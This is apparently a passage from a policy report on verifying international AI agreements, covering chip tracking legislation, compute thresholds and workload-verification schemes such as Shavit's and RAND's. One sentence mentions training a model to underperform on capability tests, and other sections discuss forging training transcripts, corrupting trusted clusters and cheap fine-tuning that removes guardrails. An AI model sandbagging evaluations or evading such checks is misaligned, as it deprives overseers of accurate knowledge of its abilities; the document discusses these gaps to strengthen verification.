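Nvidia's public position on tracking has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed compulsory location checks, calling them new, untested and potentially unfeasible. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster concedes they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

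Nvidia's products partly support Foster's version. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. About two months earlier, it had called the diversion of controlled chips insignificant.

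The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, prompted this dispute. A draft from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips have a location mechanism before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion. Infobae describes three acceptable checks: site visits, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chip. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest.

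The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed this bill and two related chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Pressure grew that month when Huang briefly resigned after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package, as Eastland reports. Congress had not yet passed that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

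The two related bills would give Congress more say over chip exports and press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Senate passed a separate bill in May to reward people who report smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that this could harm both the United States and allies that depend on American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers that the method protects privacy and would let Washington approve more exports, because officials could see whether the chips stayed where they should. Both sides are discussing buyers friendly to the United States, but China would be harder to persuade. In July 2025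 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A treaty would require Beijing to trust a tracking feature in American chips and Washington to trust one in Huawei's.

The act also leaves out most of the chips a treaty would have to cover. It applies only to exports, but 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, and it does not cover chips that China makes for itself. Officials also could not use it to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

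### Chips compared with plutonium

Chips are easier to count than bulk plutonium, and a useful number of them takes up far more room. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal fits in less than half a litre, while 8,000 H100s fill about 1,000 servers weighing more than 100 tonnes in total.

Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory, though. Nuclear inspectors have about 25 sensitive civilian plants to watch, whereas AI chips pass through many distributors and cloud companies. A state must physically possess plutonium to put it in a bomb, but a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, so a chip's location doesn't show who benefits from it. The Standard describes a proposed Remote Access Security Act that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. On 17 November 2026, the department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to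 South-East Asian countries through which Chinese companies obtain compute.

A count of chips also goes out of date much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was 20 million. The stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate a perfectly accurate count would be 1% too low after just over three days and nearly 10% too low after a month. States under IAEA safeguards report inventory changes monthly, which would be too slow for chips, so a chip register would need to record each shipment as it happened.

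The growth seems to be continuing. The compute that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 250 times the quantity above.

Fast growth does help inspectors in one way, because it makes their old mistakes matter less. A store of H100s that they missed in 2023 becomes a smaller share of the world's compute every year, and its chips eventually wear out. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a plutonium bomb, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kg that inspectors miss today will still be enough for a bomb centuries from now.

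## Whether a compute threshold marks a dangerous system

Rivals could count a country's chips perfectly and still not know what its AI systems can do. Legislators have tried to address this with compute thresholds, which place a model under special rules if its training took more than a set amount of compute, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The critics' third premise, that compute does not show what a system can do, is largely right about any single model. Compute has been a better guide to which few models are the most advanced at a given time, but it is becoming less reliable.

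### Estimating training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate for a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, for a total of 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, adding another 4 FLOP per parameter.

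Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. As a second check, the 30.84 million H100-hours Meta reported using come to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two estimates differ by less than a fifth, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

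Training compute is easier to miscalculate for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An official who put all 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as much, and would place the model well above the European Union's threshold when it is actually well below it.

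### The thresholds in law

The European Union, California and New York have all written training compute into their rules for AI developers.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Model probably counts as general-purpose: documentation, transparency, copyright policy | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
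| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report before release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

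The EU's lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the Commission as saying that a model above this figure is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

The higher figure creates a presumption that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. A developer can contest this presumption but bears the burden of proof, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's capabilities. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users.

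Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the AI Act's other duties but not those for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

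These rules require developers to report, test or publish when a model exceeds the threshold, but none of them forbids training it. If the threshold misclassifies a model, the developer does unnecessary paperwork or the model escapes some scrutiny. The threshold's accuracy would matter far more in a treaty that banned training above it.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler made the most detailed early case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which they wrote while the American executive order was still in force.

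Supporters' most practical argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before training begins. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute in advance. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a regulator that wants developers to protect the weights from theft during training can't wait for those tests.

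Outsiders can also check compute without learning trade secrets. A cloud company knows roughly how much calculation a customer bought, even if it never sees the customer's data or model. A developer cannot easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods a smaller run produces a weaker model. However, a developer could evade a capability test by training the model to do badly on it.

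Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, under assumptions they call optimistic. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small companies.

A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to capability, and historically the link has been strong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, a model from four years earlier that could barely write a coherent page. Better algorithms contributed less, the equivalent of roughly another 80-fold increase in compute over that period.

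Training compute is linked to risk through three steps. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each step is imperfect and that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. For example, if each step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

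### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. According to an often-used estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, gives a range of two to six.

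Another method produces a much wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less training compute. The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The researchers had few cases and consider the method quite unreliable.

The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the required compute fell about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the study by Ho and colleagues. These totals average about 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold a year. But for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold. Nearly three-quarters of the gain at the scale of 2023 models, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older network design with the transformer,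 which almost all language models now use.

If that is right, progress arrives in jumps, and a smooth yearly rate describes it poorly. Even if negotiators reviewed a threshold every year, a single discovery could make it obsolete between meetings. The same result is mildly reassuring about small developers, because they would gain less from each discovery than companies with the most chips.

The effect on a treaty is large at any of these rates. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to achieve today, which 8,000 H100s can perform in a year at 40% utilisation.

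| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed for a one-year run | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 37 | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 10²³ FLOP | 8 | 1 year |

At the threefold rate, the run would need only about 300 chips after three years, and they would cost about $7.5 million instead of $200 million. At the sixfold rate, the chips would cost less than $1 million and fit in five servers. A 1% error in counting the world's chips could now leave out enough for 25 such runs, and it could leave out enough for more than 600 if each run needed only 300 chips.

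*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute, or start with a very large share of it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues, who see hardware as a good way to govern AI, also concede that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of these controls over time.

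The table gives the worst case for a fixed ability, since a system that is dangerous today may be less dangerous in three years. Heim and Koessler point out that society may adapt, for example by using AI to find and repair the software flaws that hackers would exploit. They therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold would need to fall. Their argument is fair for hacking but weaker for an ability such as designing a pathogen, because defences against pathogens take much longer to build.

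A threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise over time. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that tracked the leading models would rise from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three years. One that tracked a fixed ability would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period, if the compute needed for that ability fell threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

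A fixed threshold would cover more models every year. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. An inspectorate that could examine ten models thoroughly would struggle to do the same for hundreds.

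### Capability from outside the initial training run

Developers have also found ways to improve a model with little change to the compute used in its initial training, known as pre-training. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems such as programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and never more than about 14%, except in one small robotics model. That advice is now outdated. The AI Act counts compute from later stages of training before release, and California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

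A training-compute threshold no longer works well for identifying the most capable models. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, a larger model released earlier that year. OpenAI got more out of the stages after pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure left it no time to apply them on a larger scale. A threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

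However, this comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 when the experiments leading up to that run were included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A limit on a company's total compute would have covered the research compute that a threshold for individual models missed.

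A model can also use a lot of compute without being much better than its rivals. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to take more compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can do little to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers have for research, training and inference, but not how much compute went into a particular closed model. A regulator assessing the leading systems of 2026 therefore depends mostly on what the developer declares.

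Inference adds capability after training has ended. A developer can let a model reason at length before it answers, or have it try the same problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose that a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of its attempts. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, 60 attempts would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of its training compute. Repeated attempts work best where success is easy to recognise, as in hacking, and help much less when answers take months of laboratory work to test.

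Early estimates suggest that such techniques and other improvements after pre-training are together equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the threshold rules of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none ties any duty to inference.

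The philosopher Toby Ord considers this a serious threat to the whole approach in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), but he also argues that extra inference stops helping at some point, and that a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times as much. He suggests keeping the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and adding a second, lower one. But any rule that took account of inference would have to depend on how people used a model as well as how its developer made it, and use is much harder to check. A state that relied on heavy inference would still need chips, which inspectors could look for.

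Distillation poses a different problem because it gives a small model much of a larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. A developer has the large "teacher" model produce examples and trains the smaller "student" on them. For example, a teacher with 405 billion parameters might generate a trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion.

- Writing the examples takes 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP.
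- Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training compute. Even with that included, the student model's total is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

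Fine-tuning someone else's model leaves a similar gap. Under rules that the EU's AI Office outlined before its final guidelines, a company that modified a model would take on the duties for systemic risk only if the modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Office knew of no modification that large. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to Ansari's earlier study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model at the EU's threshold, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, which can be enough to remove the model's guardrails.

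### Hooker's criticism and the replies

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She identified inference and distillation as gaps before the first reasoning models came out.

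Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters.

The two models differed less in compute than in parameters, however. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon took only about five times as much compute. This is still a clear case of less compute producing a better model. But both models were far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether compute could identify the leaders.

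Hooker also objects that nobody has justified the numbers. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but researchers have a poor record of predicting when a particular ability will appear. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ and the United States at 10²⁶, and neither explained why. Her best example is the executive order's threshold for biology, which at least one protein model exceeded sixfold without seeming much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

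Her third objection is that the laws did not define FLOP well enough. She asks how regulators should count mixture-of-experts models, several models that work together, or a model that one company trains and another trains further. For DeepSeek-V3, the answer changes the count 18-fold. But this is the easiest of her objections to meet, because negotiators can write a counting rule, as they did for the warheads on a missile.

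Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold should only pick out models worth examining, and that tests of each model's capabilities should then decide what its developer has to do. The AI Act broadly works this way, since a developer can rebut the presumption. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this approach on the grounds that capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, and that direct estimates of risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions.

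Using a compute threshold only to select models for testing answers the objection that thresholds burden harmless models, because testing can clear them. It helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, because they are never selected. Regulators can reduce that problem by setting the threshold low, but they would then have to examine many harmless models.

Another answer is to revise the threshold as technology changes, which the AI Act requires the Commission to do. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption. More than a year later, Ansari still listed 10²⁵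 as the figure in force. A treaty between rivals would probably be harder to amend than a regulation that the Commission can change itself.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median, so the line moves with incomes. A relative threshold for AI would keep the number of inspections manageable, but it could not enforce a fixed safety limit. If every model became more dangerous, the same share would still go unexamined.

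Later defenders have narrowed their claims. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 has since weakened that argument. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, admits that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It recommends using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

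This is a sensible use of a threshold in domestic regulation, for deciding whom to supervise first. It is a poor substitute for Bengio's rule against any AI capable of large-scale harm. Today's twentieth-ranked model may be more capable than the leading model of two years ago, and if that older model was dangerous, the newer one is too.

### A threshold compared with the plutonium in a bomb

Physics keeps the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium nearly constant, unlike the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for AI. A chain reaction dies out if the piece of plutonium is too small, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they can split another nucleus. Weapon designers can reduce the amount needed by compressing the metal or surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons back, but they cannot change how readily plutonium splits.

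The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Half a century later, the US Department of Energy stated that 4 kg could be enough for a weapon, a reduction of one-third. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute required for a given ability by a factor of three each year, it achieves the same reduction in less than five months. If plutonium requirements had fallen at that rate, the IAEA's 8 kg would have dropped to 300 grams within three years.

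Because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, an inventory with none missing is real evidence that a state has not built one. A compute threshold offers less assurance, since a state with no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP may still have a dangerous system, through better algorithms, distillation or heavy inference. Nobody knows how little compute a given dangerous ability requires, so negotiators cannot add a safety margin to that minimum as the IAEA did for plutonium.

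Compute is also harder to measure after the fact than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh years after a reactor produced it. Inspectors can estimate roughly how many parameters a model has from the size of its file, but not how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 405 billion parameters would have the same file size whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or 15.6 trillion, although the second run would take nearly 16 times as much compute. To distinguish the two, inspectors would have to examine the chips used for training or their operator's records.

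## Checking what declared chips are used for

An owner could declare every chip honestly and still break a treaty. They could use 8,000 H100s to serve a permitted model and start training a forbidden one on them the next day, without any change to the chip register. Unless designers made chips that could only run finished models, a treaty that limited training would need workload verification, which means checking that operators used their chips for the calculations they declared.

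Workload verification also bears on the critics' third premise, that compute doesn't show what a system can do. If inspectors could establish which model was trained on which chips, they could test that model directly instead of guessing its abilities from the amount of compute used to train it. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might trace models to chips, but they have built only a few of the parts needed.

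### Shavit's scheme

Much of the later work starts from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper assumes an operator who wants to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant, and who may have help from a government's hackers. The check it proposes has six steps.

1. The operator declares its chips and keeps a transcript of every training run. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. At first the inspectors receive only a hash of it, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the operator can't quietly replace the transcript later.

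2. Each chip keeps a record of its own work. At random moments its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it could prepare for it.

3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and examine them in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for damage. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, but most ways of doing so leave traces.

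4. For each hash, the operator produces the matching weights and the transcript that led to them. A large model is spread over many chips, so one chip holds only a slice of it. But a slice contains millions of numbers or more, and a different training run would almost certainly not produce the same ones. The inspectors then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next.

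5. They compare their results with the declared checkpoints. The two never match exactly, because small irregularities in the hardware add up, so the inspectors accept a small difference. If the transcript passes, they know how much compute the run took and what data went into it, and they can test the finished model.

6. If something doesn't fit, the inspectors follow it up. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. For ambiguous findings, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a series of increasingly costly responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the data centre, and partial penalties.

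The re-run would take place on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides accept and that has no connection to the outside world. Only the result would leave the cluster, so the inspectors would never see the operator's data or weights.

The compute needed for an inspection depends on how much of the training run inspectors repeat. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days and saves checkpoints that divide the run into 1,000 equal stretches. Repeating ten of them takes 1% of the original compute, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for 100 days. If half the stretches in the transcript were false, repeating ten at random would catch at least one false stretch 99.9% of the time. If only one in a hundred were false, the chance would be about 10%. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

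The weakest part of the scheme is the proof that a transcript is genuine. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 so that developers could show a model was their own work. Other researchers have since forged transcripts that pass the original test. A treaty would need a stronger test, which Shavit left as an open problem, because a state that knows the true transcript might be willing to use more compute to forge one than it used for the training.

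One partial remedy is to make the operator commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This is harder to do with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

Many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme needs, and the firmware cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy calculation, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore accepts that operators would have to exempt some chips at first, so the guarantee would cover only the chips they opened to monitoring.

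### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a large training run uses many chips and they need to find only one of them. If they choose at random,

chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − share of violating chips)^(chips sampled).

Suppose a company owns 800,000 H100s and uses 8,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. With 300 samples, the chance of finding at least one is

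1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For a given violating share, the total number of chips hardly affects how many samples inspectors need. If the share were 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance of finding a violation, whether the company owned one million chips or ten million.

The formula assumes that the register is complete and that the owner can't predict or influence which chips are inspected. It also assumes that inspection always detects a violating chip, and that the owner can't clean or replace the chip beforehand. A treaty's inspectors would have to ensure that each assumption holds against a government trying to undermine it.

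Shavit relaxes one assumption by allowing for chips that took part in a forbidden run but happened to record nothing. If each chip records its weights once every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in a 30-day run will hold at least one record, and the chance of detection in the example falls only from 95% to 94%. With one record every 100 days, only 26% of the chips will hold one, and the chance of detection falls to 54%. More frequent recording would help inspectors but slow training, since other chips may have to wait while one pauses to record.

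If a training run reaches twice the permitted compute, a record from its first half shows a run that was still legal at the time. The formula therefore guarantees detection only of runs at least twice the size of the inspectors' trigger, so inspectors would set the trigger at half the treaty's limit.

Shavit used this method to estimate how many inspectors would be needed. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching any 30-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

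For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the same formula gives a sample of about 15,000 chips a year, which 15 inspectors could handle. But if the world's compute kept tripling every year while the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds, the sample would have to grow ninefold a year to keep that ability under control. After two years it would reach about 1.2 million chips and require more than four times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. Shavit acknowledges the trend and replies that the most concerning runs may be the largest of their day, which would remain easy to find.

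### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, tried to design a system that would still work if any one method failed. Their working paper draws on 18 interviews with specialists and has not gone through formal peer review. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

Verification can be divided into four questions: whether the declared calculations happened as declared, whether they complied with the rules, whether the declared chips did any undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared chips. A register and inspections along the supply chain address the last question. A cheat has to defeat the checks on only one question, so the system is about as strong as its weakest set of checks.

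For each question the researchers look for evidence from six sources, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspector learns | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Code, data and weights on the chip | Signed statements about what ran, and test results | Basic features on sale; a complete system only designed |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Designed |
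| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Roughly how much calculation took place, and of what kind | Power-related signals tested on individual chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Answers on agreed topics | In use in other fields |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Answers on agreed topics | In use in other fields |
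| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems, human sources | Whatever the agencies can find, with or without consent | In operation |

Several mediocre layers could work well together. If three layers each missed 30% of violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss 0.3³, or about 3%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some are linked. For example, network taps and analog sensors would probably both send their data to a trusted cluster, so a state that corrupted the cluster would weaken both.

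The last three layers need little new technology because they rely on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Nobody knows how well these layers would work against a state that used a small, carefully vetted team. The team needed could also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

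### Security features inside the chip

A chip needs two features to report on its own work. Secure boot stops the chip from starting with unapproved system software, so the operator can't remove the part that keeps records. Confidential computing lets the chip run an agreed program on encrypted data without either side seeing the other's data. It also lets the chip sign a statement, called a hardware attestation, that identifies the program that produced the result.

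Under a treaty, this would let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. Both would receive the results. Lawfare compares this favourably with older arms control, in which inspectors had to look at sensitive weapons in person.

Some of this technology is in use. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British company Graphcore have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used existing versions in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. A basic open-source tool can certify how a chip produced a model or an output. Nobody has yet built a version that guarantees the record is complete, so an operator could still leave out a relevant run.

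No other method gives inspectors as clear a view of a chip's work. But researchers working alone and on small budgets have broken leading companies' security features several times. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

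A more drastic design would make chips block calculations that break the rules. This would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and would give whoever controlled the approvals power over another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve each such action.

### Monitors outside the chip

Separate monitors avoid some of these problems, because engineers can attach them to chips already in use and design them for security alone. Network taps can distinguish training from inference because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that serve a model mostly exchange text. Inspectors could record a random sample of this traffic and have a trusted cluster compare it with the declared work.

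A tap would work best right beside the chip, where it could capture all the data, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment to fit it. A tap further away would capture less. The data must also be unencrypted, or the operator must share the key, which may make theft easier.

Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power draw, and support a kind of accounting that resembles the IAEA's balance for plutonium:

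unaccounted compute = compute estimated from the sensors − compute needed for the declared work

As at a reprocessing plant, the result is only as good as the measurements. Suppose the error is 5% in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. That is the work of 5,000 chips, which over a year at 40% utilisation comes to

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

more than six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitors outside the chip suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction is tolerable. This is likeliest in the early years of a treaty, before better algorithms make that fraction more valuable.

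Keeping errors small also costs money, because inspectors might need a sensor or a tap for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### Trusting the other side's hardware

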